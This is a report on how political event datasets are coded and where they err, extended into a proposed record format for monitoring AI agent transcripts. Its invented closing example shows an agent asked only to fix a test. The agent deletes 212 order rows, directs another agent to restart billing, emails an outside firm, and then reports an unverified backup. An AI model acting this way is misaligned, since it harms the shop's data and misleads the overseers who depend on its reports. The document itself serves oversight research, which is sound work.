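Recall is harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of what happened. Douglass and colleagues built a substitute list for each of two crises. They collected 2,020 documents about the Cuban Missile Crisis and 971 about the 2014 conflict in Crimea and the Donbas, and used software to find details that recurred across them. They kept the 51 details for Cuba and 30 for Ukraine that appeared in at least five documents, then checked by hand which of these each data set contained.

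ICBe, the hand-coded data set by Douglass and colleagues, includes more of these details than any automated system except ICEWS, though they caution that with so few details the differences are not statistically meaningful. The narratives that ICBe's coders read contain only 17 of the 51 Cuban details, so even perfect coding would have missed two-thirds of the list. For Ukraine, the narratives contain 23 of 30.

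The larger difference was in precision. ICEWS contains 263 records of somebody detonating a nuclear weapon between 1995 and 2019, though nobody used one in war during that time. In the Ukrainian case, the crisis began when Ukraine backed out of a trade deal with the European Union. ICEWS has dozens of "sign formal agreement" records from that time because newspapers were discussing a signing that did not happen. It also kept recording rejections of the deal by President Viktor Yanukovych after he had lost power, because later articles explained why he fell. Automated systems that code everything in the news find most of the important events, but mix them in with several hundred thousand others. Douglass and colleagues cite two further checks of ICEWS, which put its precision at 80% for protests in general and 46.1% for networks of anti-government protest.

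The false signatures are a failure to register event mode, and a coder could easily make the same mistake with an agent's transcript.

### Small language models with a codebook

He et al. tested how much a codebook helps language models to code events. They used four open models (Gemma 2, Qwen2.5, Mistral and Llama 3.1) and 1,033 news examples coded under PLOVER. The models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each example already had its actor and target marked, and the model had to choose one of 15 categories.

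The simplest prompt contained only the category names, and a second version added short definitions. The fullest codebook also had worked examples, guidance on event mode and rules for categories that coders often confuse. For instance, peacekeepers sent to help count as AID, not MOBILIZE. He and colleagues also tried other ways of prompting and two older systems. The language model scores are averages over all four models.

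| Method | Macro-F1, 15 categories |
|---|---|
| Category names only | 0.457 |
| Dictionary coder (Universal PETRARCH) | 0.463 |
| Fullest codebook, with step-by-step reasoning | 0.477 |
| One labelled example per category, no definitions | 0.490 |
| Short definitions | 0.574 |
| Relevant parts of the codebook, retrieved for each example | 0.588 |
| Fullest codebook | 0.633 |
| ZSP, the inference system with a decision tree | 0.824 |

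Given only the category names, the models did no better than a dictionary. The codebook helped most with fine distinctions. When He and colleagues scored only whether an event was cooperation or conflict, adding the codebook raised the average from 0.893 to 0.914. With four groups, which also separate words from deeds, it raised the average from 0.597 to 0.808. The best single model, Gemma 2, reached 0.718 on the 15 categories.

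ZSP beat all of them by a wide margin, even though it uses an older kind of model. Its advantage comes from the statements and event-mode rules that people wrote by hand for this scheme. The comparison somewhat favours ZSP, because the same earlier paper introduced both the system and the test examples. Still, the result suggests that breaking the decision into explicit steps can help more than a longer prompt, at least for small models.

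He and colleagues then checked whether the models were following the codebook. On a subset of 312 examples, they reversed the order of the codebook's entries without changing the definitions. This changed 21.2% of the predictions with the fullest codebook, an average of about 66 codes per model, and 25.5% with short definitions. Overall accuracy hardly moved, rising from 61.9% to 62.5%, or about two more correct codes per model.

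The accuracy score alone would not have revealed the changes. Their effect on monthly totals depends on whether they cancel out within each category, which He and colleagues did not measure. But the order of the codebook could determine whether any single record was coded as THREATEN or PROTEST. They also did not give human coders a reversed codebook, so we don't know whether people would be more consistent.

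Another test swapped the category names. The definition of a protest, for example, had the name MOBILIZE, so a model that followed the definitions should have answered MOBILIZE for a hunger strike. The models almost always failed. Weighted F1, which counts common categories more heavily, was 0.081 with the fullest codebook and at most 0.191 with any method. In one case, the definition of a threat had the name AID, but the answer for "North Korea threatened to shell the Christmas tree" was still THREATEN.

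This result is weaker evidence than it looks that the models rely on the ordinary meaning of the names and ignore the definitions. He and colleagues admit that they changed the name at the head of each entry but left the old names in the general instruction, the sample answers and some of the definitions. Under the instruction, a protest to make a request still counted as PROTEST. A model that answered PROTEST may have ignored the new definition or followed the instruction. The scores don't show which, so the result from reversing the codebook is more trustworthy.

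### Do stronger models do better?

No one seems to have published the same tests on a leading model from late 2026. Research on codebooks has mostly used small open models, which are cheap to run many times. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) used models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (November 2026), a study of which part of a prompt governs the coding, still uses Mistral as its main model.

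The nearest evidence on stronger models comes from *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026). The three researchers took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 political science studies, such as whether a text concerns gun control. They and 13 language models then answered each question for 100 texts. The models ranged from Mistral 7B to Claude Opus 4.6 (released February 2026) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026). The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

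| Agreement (alpha) | Between humans | Between models and humans, without Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Seven questions on which humans agreed more | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven questions on which humans agreed less | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

Recent models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. The same texts were also difficult for both. In the first group of studies, a model matched a given human on about 89% of the texts where the other two humans agreed, and on 66% of those where they differed.

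A clearer codebook helped here too, raising agreement between humans on whether a text was about an adversary's domestic politics from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most recent models also improved, but Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B got worse, apparently because they couldn't handle the longer instructions. He and colleagues used four model families, including these two, so their results probably understate what a current model can do with a full codebook.

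That does not yet show that strong models produce correct event records. A yes-or-no question about a topic doesn't require a coder to identify an actor and a target, or to tell a threat from an attack. The human coders had no practice rounds and did not discuss difficult cases, so a trained team would probably have set a higher standard. If a misleading text fools both people and models, their agreement is not evidence that they are right.

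Small models can code events very accurately after training on the task. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) used language models to sort conflict events from Nigeria and Cameroon into six types, then compared the results with the hand-coded labels of ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data). Four small general-purpose models were right 62–79% of the time, while two models that Muki and Owolabi trained on 81,104 African events from ACLED were right 94–97% of the time. The texts were the short descriptions in ACLED's own records, which are presumably tidier than newspaper articles. Training such a model also requires a large set of coded examples, and nobody has one for agent logs.

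As automated coders improve, mistakes in the reference labels matter more. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) examines a hand-coded data set on political violence in Pakistan and finds nearly identical reports with conflicting labels. A report that police destroyed four hideouts of a Pakistani Taliban commander is labeled a government attack on civilians, while a report that helicopter gunships destroyed at least three militant hideouts is labeled an attack on an armed group. Neither report mentions casualties. A program that gave both reports the same label would be marked wrong on at least one of them, even if its rule were sensible.

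Nakamura and colleagues suggest using disagreement between models to find such cases. When models applying the same codebook give different answers, a person should read the text and, where possible, clarify the rule. This works well for ambiguous wording, but it cannot find an error that all the models share.

### From correct fields to correct records

Most of the scores above concern one field, the type of event. An event record is useful for oversight only if the actor, action and target are all correct, because "the agent deleted the backups" and "the administrator deleted the backups" call for different responses. Suppose that each of the three fields is right 90% of the time and that the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one field makes a mistake in another no more or less likely. The share of fully correct records is then

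0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or about 73%.

An incident may consist of several steps. An agent might read a password, log in to a server, copy a file and send it to an outside address. If a coder turns these into four records, all twelve fields must be right for the whole account to be right, and the probability falls to 0.729⁴, or about 28%. The same calculation for other levels of accuracy gives:

| Each field correct | Record with three fields correct | Chain of four records correct |
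|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 7% |
| 90% | 73% | 28% |
| 95% | 86% | 54% |
| 99% | 97% | 89% |

To get nine out of ten such chains entirely right, a coder would need about 99.1% accuracy in every field.

Some fields are harder to code than others. *Using LLMs to create analytical datasets* (2025), a study of violence in Colombia, checked a language model's output for 514 newspaper articles. The model identified the attacker correctly in 96.0% of them, the type of violence in 86.6% and the type of victim in 84.6%. If the errors were independent, all three fields would be right in about 70% of articles. Perfecting the attacker field would raise this only to 73%, while raising the victim field to 95% would bring it to 79%, so it makes sense to improve the weakest field first.

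The true share of fully correct records can be higher or lower than the estimate that assumes errors in different fields are independent. At best, every error falls in the same articles, and 84.6% of the records are fully correct. At worst, no article has more than one error, and the share is 67.2%. The findings of Nakamura and colleagues make some clustering likely, because a confusing text tends to cause trouble for every coder and perhaps in every field. For three fields at 90% accuracy each, the range is 70% to 90%, so the 73% from independence is close to the worst case.

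The range for a chain is much wider. With twelve fields that are each 90% accurate, anywhere from 0% to 90% of chains could be fully correct. If the records in a chain are always right or wrong together, the share stays at 73%, the same as for a single record. This could happen when a coder identifies the agent's account once and reuses that identification, so that a mistake in it makes all four records wrong. The 28% therefore only illustrates how quickly errors can build up, and finding the actual number would require a test on real logs.

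*LEMONADE* (Semnani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing whole records. Its data set contains 39,786 ACLED events in 20 languages. A system must identify the type of event, link the parties to a list of 10,707 known actors, and fill in details such as the location and the number of deaths. Semnani and colleagues compared GPT-4o, a leading 2024 model that was not trained on these data, with a much smaller model they trained for the task.

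| Task | GPT-4o, F1 | Trained 8-billion-parameter model, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of event | 79.6 | 87.5 |
| Details other than the actors | 84.6 | 89.0 |
| Linking the actors | 45.7 | 82.7 |
| All tasks in sequence | 58.3 | 78.4 |

In the last row, if the event type is wrong, every other field in the record also counts as wrong. A record with the right type still gets credit for each correct field, even if others are wrong, so the share of records with no errors is presumably lower than these scores.

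King and Lowe did not test actor coding because they considered it much easier than coding the event type. For GPT-4o, however, actors were by far the hardest part. The task had become harder, since the system had to choose among thousands of specific groups, many without a Wikipedia page. The trained model did well on average but poorly on actors that were not in its training data. It scored 12.6 on those, below GPT-4o's 20.0, compared with 84.5 on actors that were in the data.

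When a text describes several events, a coder may also find all the right parties but attach one of them to the wrong event. *MDAF* (Ma, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a system for coding government statements on foreign policy, is designed to prevent this by isolating each event and identifying its actor and target before coding anything else. This makes the later steps easier, but any mistake in the first step carries over to them. For example, if the system assigns an action to the wrong party, the record will be false even if it describes the action itself perfectly.

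## Which events and actors do event datasets over-count or miss?

One data set can be far more misleading than another with the same error rate if its errors are biased, meaning they tend to be in the same direction. Random errors affect all kinds of events alike and largely cancel out in big totals, but biased errors remain however big the totals get.

Suppose a city and the surrounding countryside have the same number of attacks. In one case, newspapers report 60% of the attacks in both places. In the other, they report 80% of those in the city and 40% of those in the countryside.

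| Attacks in each place | Even coverage | Uneven coverage (city, countryside) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 each, give or take 10 | 80 and 40, give or take 10 |
| 10,000 | 6,000 each, give or take 100 | 8,000 and 4,000, give or take 100 |

A small sample with even coverage might make one place look somewhat more violent by chance, and a larger sample corrects this. A larger sample doesn't correct for uneven coverage, so the city still looks twice as violent and the researcher becomes more confident of a false conclusion.

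In *How Events Enter (or Not) Data Sets*, Demarest and Langer (2019) adapt a framework that survey researchers use to keep track of such errors. Their Total Event Error framework goes through a project step by step. At each step it separates representation error, which concerns the events that get into the data, from measurement error, which concerns what the data contain about them. Both can be random or biased. Here is how the framework might apply to a militia's attack on a village market:

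| Step | How the attack could go missing | How its record could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing outlets | only a local paper covers it, and the project uses foreign news agencies | the paper prints the army's death toll |
| Choosing reports | the project codes only Monday editions | the report is vague about the attackers |
| Writing the codebook or dictionary | the definition requires a known armed group | two categories fit equally well |
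| Coding | the coder overlooks a short item | the coder enters the capital as the location |
| Analysis | the analyst's correction for unreported attacks is too small | the analyst guesses a missing location |

### Which events reach the news

An incident can enter an event dataset only if someone writes about it, and this is probably the biggest filter, as Schrodt (2015) argues in *Event data in forecasting models*. Reporters cannot enter many war zones, some governments censor the press, and editors want stories that people will read. Press conferences are easy to cover and violence attracts readers, so both get plenty of coverage, while long negotiations and low-level conflict are covered much less consistently. According to Schrodt, comments and meetings make up 30% to 50% of most event data, and violent events are over-represented.

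Even violent events don't always make the news. Demarest and Langer describe a 2016 study in which the political scientist Nils Weidmann compared a news-based data set on the war in Afghanistan with US military incident reports published by WikiLeaks. Events in areas with mobile phone coverage were significantly more likely to reach the news. A researcher with only the news-based data might conclude that phones encourage violence, when phones may just help reporters hear about it. The military presumably missed some attacks too, but its reports didn't depend on journalists.

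Media attention also fades as a conflict goes on. Gerner and Schrodt studied the first three years of the Palestinian intifada, in a paper whose abstract appears in Parus Analytics' *Automated Coding Papers*. They compared uses of force reported by Reuters and *The New York Times* with the records of a human rights data centre in Jerusalem. The correlation between the three sources declined over time. The two news sources diverged from each other in much the same pattern as they did from the human rights data, so where no independent record exists, growing disagreement between outlets may be a sign that coverage is fading.

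Some countries consistently get far more media attention than others. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) divided the number of English-language conflict articles in GDELT by the number of ACLED events for 22 countries from January 2020 to February 2026.

| Country | Articles per ACLED event |
|---|---|
| Myanmar | 0.29 |
| South Sudan | 1.02 |
| Ukraine | 4.21 |
| Lebanon | 6.51 |
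| Iran | 12.12 |
| Israel | 63.9 |

Ukraine had the most articles in total, about 1.1 million, but also the most events. For Myanmar, a project relying on GDELT's English-language articles would have had only 29 articles for every 100 events. This low figure doesn't mean that ACLED missed events there, because ACLED also uses local partners and reports from aid organisations. ACLED probably misses more events in places with few reporters, so Nemkova thinks the true gap is larger.

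### Why more outlets can add noise

The obvious remedy is to read more outlets, especially local ones. Demarest and Langer cite evidence that international newspapers report fewer protests in Argentina, Mexico and Paraguay than national papers do. They found a similar result in their own comparison for Nigeria, and in Indonesia district newspapers reported more violent incidents than provincial ones. The choice of outlet can also change a study's conclusions. In another paper on the Parus Analytics page, Reeves, Shellman and Stewart used five news services to study Indonesia and Cambodia from 1980 to 2004. Their statistical models supported different conclusions depending on the service, especially in analyses of individual political groups.

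Local outlets are also biased. Governments may censor them, and several studies have found that conservative newspapers under-report violent demonstrations to discourage imitators. A human coder can allow for these biases by comparing reports, ignoring repetition and discarding accounts that are not credible. Schrodt therefore sees virtually no downside to giving human coders more outlets.

Software that codes each report separately has no such safeguard. Suppose it produces one record from each of *n* reports of an incident, and each record is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others. Schrodt's argument then comes down to two formulas:

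Chance of at least one correct record = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Expected number of wrong records = n × (1 − p)

For a coder that is right 80% of the time, this gives:

| Reports of the incident | Chance of at least one correct record | Expected wrong records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 99.2% | 0.6 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 2 |
| 50 | almost 100% | 10 |

After the first few reports, more reports bring almost no benefit, but errors keep accumulating. The one-a-day filter raises the proportion of wrong records. With ten reports, it could merge eight correct copies into one record and leave two wrong ones.

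In practice, the errors are not independent. If ten newspapers reprint an agency story word for word, every copy will receive the same code, right or wrong. But Schrodt points out that even slight editing can change the code.

This noise can also become bias, because the most heavily covered places get the most false records. At Nemkova's ratios, a coder with a 20% error rate would produce about 13 wrong records per event in Israel and about 6 per 100 events in Myanmar, before any filtering. These figures are only illustrative, since many articles don't describe a single new event.

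Schrodt also compared ICEWS, which used about 200 outlets, with a data set based only on the BBC's monitoring of foreign broadcasts. The correlation between their weekly counts was typically about 0.45, which means that one set of counts accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other. Schrodt found the correlation surprisingly high and took it as a sign that the extra outlets added little, but they could still have made a large difference to the counts.

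The better remedy is to group the reports of each incident before coding them. A current language model could probably read a whole group and reconcile the accounts as a person would, though this would need testing. Keeping only the codes that several outlets support would be simpler, but it would favour reprinted agency stories and discard anything that only a local paper reported.

### Unknown actors and wrong places

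Even a clear report produces no usable record if the coder doesn't recognise the parties. The ICEWS dictionary had more than 100,000 entries for actors, and its writers had to decide which groups to include. Software applies the same dictionary to every report, so one coder's prejudices cannot affect individual records. But the dictionary can contain the prejudices of the people who wrote it.

Event datasets also easily miss minor actors, because these tend to appear later in a story. Schrodt and Gerner coded Reuters reports on the Persian Gulf from 1979 to 1997 twice, and got 48,721 events from the opening sentences and 264,421 from the full stories. For major actors such as Iran and the United States, the two monthly series generally correlated above 0.75. For the United Arab Emirates, the full stories contained far more events than the opening sentences, so a coder that read only opening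 sentences would have made the country look inactive.

Replacing the dictionary with a trained model doesn't remove this problem. Semnani and colleagues' model did poorly on unfamiliar actors, so it would be least reliable for a new armed group, which may be the actor an analyst most needs to notice. Careful human coders also leave parties out more often than they choose the wrong event type. When ACLED's quality team checked 1,265 randomly chosen events, it found missing parties in 32 and the wrong event type in five.

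Human coders can also miss whole events. In a study of protest in four Western European countries, both coders recorded only about 60% of the protests, and a later project reached about 70%. When another team used UN peacekeeping reports, the coders' overlap was between 18% and 41%. Demarest and Langer think coders are more likely to miss small events than those in the headlines, which would reinforce the bias already in the news.

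Event locations are hard to code because most articles mention several places. *Lost in Space* (Lee, Liu and Ward, 2016) examined 250 articles about protests in China and found 614 place words, only 314 of which named the location of an event. In one story, a French news agency reported from Beijing that more than 7,000 workers were on strike at a factory in southern China. The strike was in Guangdong province, but ICEWS placed it in Beijing, probably because its software chose the place name closest to the verb. A researcher who mapped such records could conclude that Chinese protests are concentrated in the capital.

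Weidmann compared the locations in the news-based Afghan data with those in the military reports and advised against using the news-based data for analysis at distances under 50 km. If the location errors are random, a map of whole provinces may still be roughly right, but errors that favour the capital would distort that map too. Another comparison with human coding found signs of this bias in GDELT. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier to decide which place words were event locations. Its accuracy was close to 90% for articles with one correct location, but more than 30% of the Syrian stories they examined had several.

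### What the categories leave out

Data sets can differ widely even when their coders make no mistakes. *Mapping the long-term trajectories of political violence in Africa* (2026) uses ACLED because that data set includes riots and protests, whereas the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's event data set contains only organised violence within formal armed conflicts. A country with many riots and no war would therefore look peaceful in the Uppsala data but not in ACLED. Death tolls can also differ because projects have different rules for handling conflicting reports. If three newspapers put the death toll of an attack at 10, 20 and 60, a project that uses the mean would record 30, while one that uses the lowest figure would record 10.

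Some categories also specify who can commit an act. One of the codebooks that Nakamura and colleagues used defines terrorism as violence by "subnational groups or clandestine agents" against noncombatants. If an army openly bombed a market to frighten its opponents, the attack would not count as terrorism. A researcher using these codes to compare terrorism by governments and rebels would find almost none by governments, but only because of the definition.

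Event datasets can also miss whole subjects. Bagozzi and Schrodt used software to find recurring topics in news reports from 61 countries between 2000 and 2011. Economic and institutional topics appeared regularly, but the main event ontologies covered them poorly because their designers had concentrated on violent conflict.

### Does the actor's name change the code?

A language model could add another bias by coding the same act differently depending on who commits it. The best test is to change only the name. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) wrote 61 scenarios involving violations of international law, with blanks for the aggressor and the target. They filled the blanks with 32 pairs of countries, each in both orders. Half of the pairs, such as Russia and Ukraine, were in conflict or political tension. The other half, the controls, consisted of calm pairs, such as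 France and Germany, and invented countries.

Seven open models classified the act under international law, rated its severity, or defended one of the two sides, for a total of 5,600 pairs of prompts. Claude Opus 4.5 compared the two answers in each pair and scored their differences from 0 to 15. Every model treated the countries in conflict or tension less evenly than the controls, with gaps between 0.50 and 2.11 points. Rewording the opening sentence also changed the answers, so some of the inconsistency had nothing to do with countries. Swapping the countries added 1.24 points to the effect of rewording for pairs in conflict or tension and 0.57 for the controls.

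In 22.3% of the country pairs in conflict or tension, one model, Qwen3.5-122B, rejected the scenario as untrue for only one of the two countries. When Abboud and colleagues left out those pairs, the model's score for countries in conflict or tension fell from 4.96 to 3.27. An event coder that behaved like this might discard true reports about certain countries.

These scores are only indirect evidence about event coding. The models wrote free-form legal analysis with little or no reasoning first, and two answers can differ in tone without leading to different event codes. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) reports a test with fixed labels. The researchers put different politicians' names in the same sentences, in six languages, and asked models whether each sentence was favourable to the person. Across nearly 25 million data points, every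 model's labels varied significantly with the name. Replacing real names with plausible fictional ones reduced this variation, and larger models were more accurate. This evidence is also indirect, because sentiment is not an event category.

Muki and Owolabi used event categories and found that, in Nigeria, the models labelled events with state actors as violence against civilians much less often than events with other armed groups. The gap was 36.4 percentage points for Llama. This measure ignores the correct labels, so an unbiased model would also show a gap if the two groups behaved differently.

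The results for AfroConfliBERT, one of the models Muki and Owolabi trained, suggest that this explains most of the gap. The model correctly labelled 97.2% of a set of 1,000 Nigerian events, half of which involved state actors, but still had a gap of 30.7 points. Its 28 errors could each have changed the gap by at most 0.2 points, or 5.6 points in total, so the gap in ACLED's own labels must be at least 25 points.

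Comparing error rates is more informative. In Nigeria, Mistral recognised real violence against civilians 22.5 percentage points less often when a state actor was responsible, while Llama showed no difference. In Cameroon, Olmo recognised state violence 8.9 points more often than non-state violence. The models were tested on different events for state and non-state actors, so some events may have been harder to classify.

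Muki and Owolabi then replaced the actor's name within the same report. The swaps changed between 0% and 20% of the codes, depending on the model and country, and none of the rates differed significantly from those for harmless edits, such as replacing "Monday" with "Tuesday". But many of the swaps replaced one name for government forces with another, such as "military" with "security forces", so the test provides little evidence about whether a model would treat soldiers and rebels alike.

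Loaded wording had a clearer effect. In the Nigerian reports, adding "using excessive force" changed 19.3% of the codes, compared with 4.4% for harmless edits, and "unprovoked" changed 21.1%. Some of these changes may be reasonable, since an unprovoked attack is less likely to be a battle. Even so, they show how an outlet's choice of words can affect the event code. (The paper's highest figure, 66.7% for "violating human rights" in Cameroon, comes from only six cases.)

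Researchers could test whether actors' identities affect the codes by swapping soldiers and rebels, or two rival countries, in sentences with known codes. They would then count how many codes change beyond the rate for edits that shouldn't affect the code. They could run the same test on agent logs by swapping the names of AI models or their developers. They could also hide the names while the model codes the action, but the model would still need to be given each party's role because some definitions, such as that of terrorism, depend on it.

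### Can a biased series still show a trend?

Many users of event data accept that the data are biased but argue that comparisons over time are still valid if the bias stays the same. For example, if attacks rise from 100 one year to 150 the next and newspapers report 40% of them in both years, the records show the correct increase of 50%.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Actual attacks | 100 | 150 |
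| Recorded, if coverage stays at 40% | 40 | 60 |
| Recorded, if coverage falls to 25% | 40 | about 38 |

In the last row, violence appears to fall slightly when it has risen by half. Fading attention could produce this pattern in a long war, and the spread of mobile phones could produce the opposite. The argument also doesn't help with comparisons between countries, because a bias can be stable in each country and still differ between them. Very large differences may still show, and Schrodt remarks that even noisy data are enough to tell Somalia from Switzerland.

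Event counts for the most recent weeks need extra caution because some reports arrive late. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026) argues that the factors that bias event data should also delay reports. A remote region may therefore look calmer than it is until the missing records arrive.

Changing the coding software can change event counts even when the news stays the same. Schrodt ran both TABARI and the newer PETRARCH on 35 years of reports about the Middle East. For most pairs of actors, PETRARCH found only about half as many material conflict events, presumably because it removed false ones. If a project had switched programs without recoding its older reports, violence would have appeared to fall by about half at the switch. Language models carry a similar risk, since He and colleagues changed a fifth of the codes just by reversing the codebook. A company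 that replaces the model behind its event coder could easily mistake the resulting change in counts for a change in its agents' behaviour.

When a dataset's coding software changes, recoding the old texts with the new version keeps the counts comparable. If that costs too much, a project can run both versions on the same few months of text and compare the results for each category and each pair of actors. Neither method can correct for a change in coverage, because events that were not covered left no text to recode. The same applies to an agent's log if the operator starts or stops storing certain actions.

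## How would an agent's transcript be coded as events?

Nobody seems to have coded agent transcripts with CAMEO, PLOVER or any other conflict ontology. Researchers who classify what agents do have written their own lists, and *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) notes that the field still lacks a standard way to analyse such logs.

The nearest thing to a codebook is Act-ONOMY, which *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) derives from 565 descriptions of agents in research papers. It has 10 actions, such as planning, reasoning and executing, divided into 46 subactions and 120 finer categories. Two of the researchers independently coded 20 new descriptions and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 for actions and 0.72 for subactions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That agreement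 is high, but 20 descriptions are a small sample, and descriptions in papers are probably tidier than transcripts.

Act-ONOMY describes how an agent works. For example, Gao and colleagues found that agents recognised they could not check their work but submitted it anyway in 4 of 16 failed runs and 1 of 16 successful ones. The labels do not record the target of an action, so running a test and deleting a customer's data would probably both count as executing.

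Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, come closer to event data. They extracted 94,813 events from 557 real coding sessions, using a list of 20 kinds of action. They coded in detail only the 3,033 events that involve documentation, because they wanted to know which documents agents read and write.

The format below is therefore a proposal. It combines parts of PLOVER with fields from existing agent logs, and nobody has tested the combination.

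### What carries over from PLOVER

Direction and event mode apply directly to agent transcripts, which also have to show who acted on whom and whether the act took place. Hierarchy is useful too, because a monitor may sometimes need to find every change to a system and sometimes only deletions.

Most of PLOVER's categories, such as those for protests and troop mobilisation, describe things agents rarely do. PLOVER also has no category for opening a file or running a program, which is most of what a coding agent does. A few of the verbal categories, such as REQUEST, REJECT and THREATEN, might help classify the messages agents send.

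PLOVER's division of events into cooperation and conflict doesn't fit agent transcripts either. An ASSAULT is hostile no matter who ordered it, but an agent that deletes a folder may be doing what the user asked. The record therefore needs a separate field for whether an action was a problem, which depends largely on the task.

### A record format

| Field | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | the person or agent that acted | repair agent |
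| On behalf of | the person whose assignment the actor was carrying out | Mara, a developer |
| Action | a category from a fixed list | CHANGE: delete |
| Target | the party, system or file acted on, and its owner | orders table in the shop's database |
| Event mode | planned, promised, attempted, completed, refused or ended | completed |
| In task | whether the assignment authorised the action: yes, no or unclear | no |
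| Evidence | the log line, and whether it is an observation or the agent's own report | line 3, observed |

A record also needs a time and an identifier, which most logs already supply.

**On behalf of.** This field is easy to fill in when the agent acts but may be impossible to reconstruct later. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) gives an example in which an agent reads a document, searches a Slack channel, reads another document, posts a draft summary to the channel and writes a report. The five actions happen close together under one user's account. They could all belong to one assignment, or the document work could be one assignment and the Slack work another. Grouping them by trace, the identifier that links the operations set off by one request, would give five assignments.

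Mishra and Sharad prove that if a log doesn't record which assignment each action belongs to, at least two allocations of actions to assignments are consistent with it, so no method can determine the right one from the log alone. One of their illustrations, with six actions, doesn't work because grouping by tool and grouping by trace give the same result, but the proof doesn't depend on it. In practice, an analyst could often make a good guess from the content of the actions. To avoid guessing, Mishra and Sharad put a gateway between the agent and its tools that attaches an assignment number to every call. If the agent passes work to a second agent, the new assignment keeps a link to the original one.

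**Action.** Mishra and Sharad require only four verbs, which are read, write, share and invoke. Splitting "invoke" into running a program and instructing another agent gives a short list to start from:

| Category | Includes |
|---|---|
| READ | opening a file, querying a database |
| CHANGE | creating, editing, deleting, restarting, altering access rights |
| SEND | passing a message, file or data to another party |
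| RUN | running a program or a test |
| INSTRUCT | giving another agent or a person work to do |

These categories would need written rules for actions that fit more than one. Running a program that deletes files, for instance, should count as CHANGE and not RUN, because a monitor needs to find the deletion.

**Target.** A file name is often not enough, because deleting `orders` from a test database is routine, while deleting it from the live one could be a disaster. Mishra and Sharad's format has optional labels for the type of resource, its sensitivity, and whether data leaves the organisation.

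**Event mode.** A tool call shows only an attempt. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) studied 45 coding sessions on one Intel engineer's computer and found that 40 of 3,548 requests to edit a file (1.1%) never succeeded. Coding the requests alone would have recorded 40 edits that did not happen. The paper's software therefore marks each request as proposed, then changes it to acknowledged, rejected or timed out when it finds the result. "Acknowledged" corresponds to a completed event and "rejected" to an attempted one. A request that timed out is harder to code because the server may have made the change without replying in time, so it should stay "attempted" until somebody checks.

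**In task.** Whether an action falls within the agent's task is separate from whether the system permits it. *Observability*, a Kube Agentic Networking proposal for logging agents on the Kubernetes platform, gives an example in which the system refuses an agent's request to delete customer data because the agent lacks the necessary rights. A log entry for that refusal is useful, but an agent with broad rights could delete the same data without being refused, even if the user had asked only for a spelling correction.

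**Evidence.** Each coded event should point to a line in the transcript that a person can read. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of language-model agents in a simulated world, applies this rule strictly. It prompts a model to tag events in an agent's log from a fixed list, quote the exact words that support each tag, and leave out any event without an exact quote. A program can check that the quoted words are in the log, but not that they support the tag.

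The evidence field should also separate what the system observed from what the agent said about itself. *AgentOps Observability for Failure Detection and Attribution* (Pei, 2026) makes this distinction with the labels "observed", "self-reported" and "derived". It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards.

An event record is safer if it points to a line in the raw log instead of copying it, because the line may contain a password or access key. Khan and K S found strings that looked like these in 1,326 raw log entries from 16 of the 45 sessions. Their event records are a fifth the size of the raw logs and contain none of these strings. Researchers still have to keep the raw logs, with restricted access, so that others can check the records.

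### An invented example

The transcript below is invented. Mara, a developer at an online shop, asks an agent to repair a failing test.

| Line | Log entry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mara tells the repair agent to repair `test_totals` and change nothing outside the `shop` repository | – |
| 2 | The repair agent edits `shop/tests/test_totals.py` | success |
| 3 | The repair agent runs `psql $DB_URL -c "DELETE FROM orders WHERE total IS NULL"` | `DELETE 212` |
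| 4 | The repair agent tells the operations agent to restart the billing service | accepted |
| 5 | The operations agent runs `systemctl restart billing` | `Access denied` |
| 6 | The repair agent emails PayLink, an outside payment company, to ask why some orders have no total | sent |
| 7 | The repair agent runs `pytest shop/tests/test_totals.py` | `1 passed` |
| 8 | The repair agent tells Mara that the test passes and that it has backed up the orders table | – |

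The command in line 3 deletes every order that has no total, and the database's reply shows that 212 rows are gone. A coder might turn the transcript into these records:

| No. | Actor | On behalf of | Action | Target | Event mode | In task | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mara | herself | INSTRUCT | repair agent | completed | – | line 1, observed |
| 2 | repair agent | Mara | CHANGE: edit | test file | completed | yes | line 2, observed |
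| 3 | repair agent | Mara | CHANGE: delete | 212 rows of the orders table | completed | no | line 3, observed |
| 4 | repair agent | Mara | INSTRUCT | operations agent | completed | no | line 4, observed |
| 5 | operations agent | Mara, through the repair agent | CHANGE: restart | billing service | attempted | no | line 5, observed |
| 6 | repair agent | Mara | SEND: message | PayLink | completed | no | line 6, observed |
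| 7 | repair agent | Mara | RUN: test | test file | completed | yes | line 7, observed |
| 8 | repair agent | Mara | RUN: test | test file | completed | yes | line 8, self-reported |
| 9 | repair agent | Mara | CHANGE: create | backup of the orders table | completed | unclear | line 8, self-reported |

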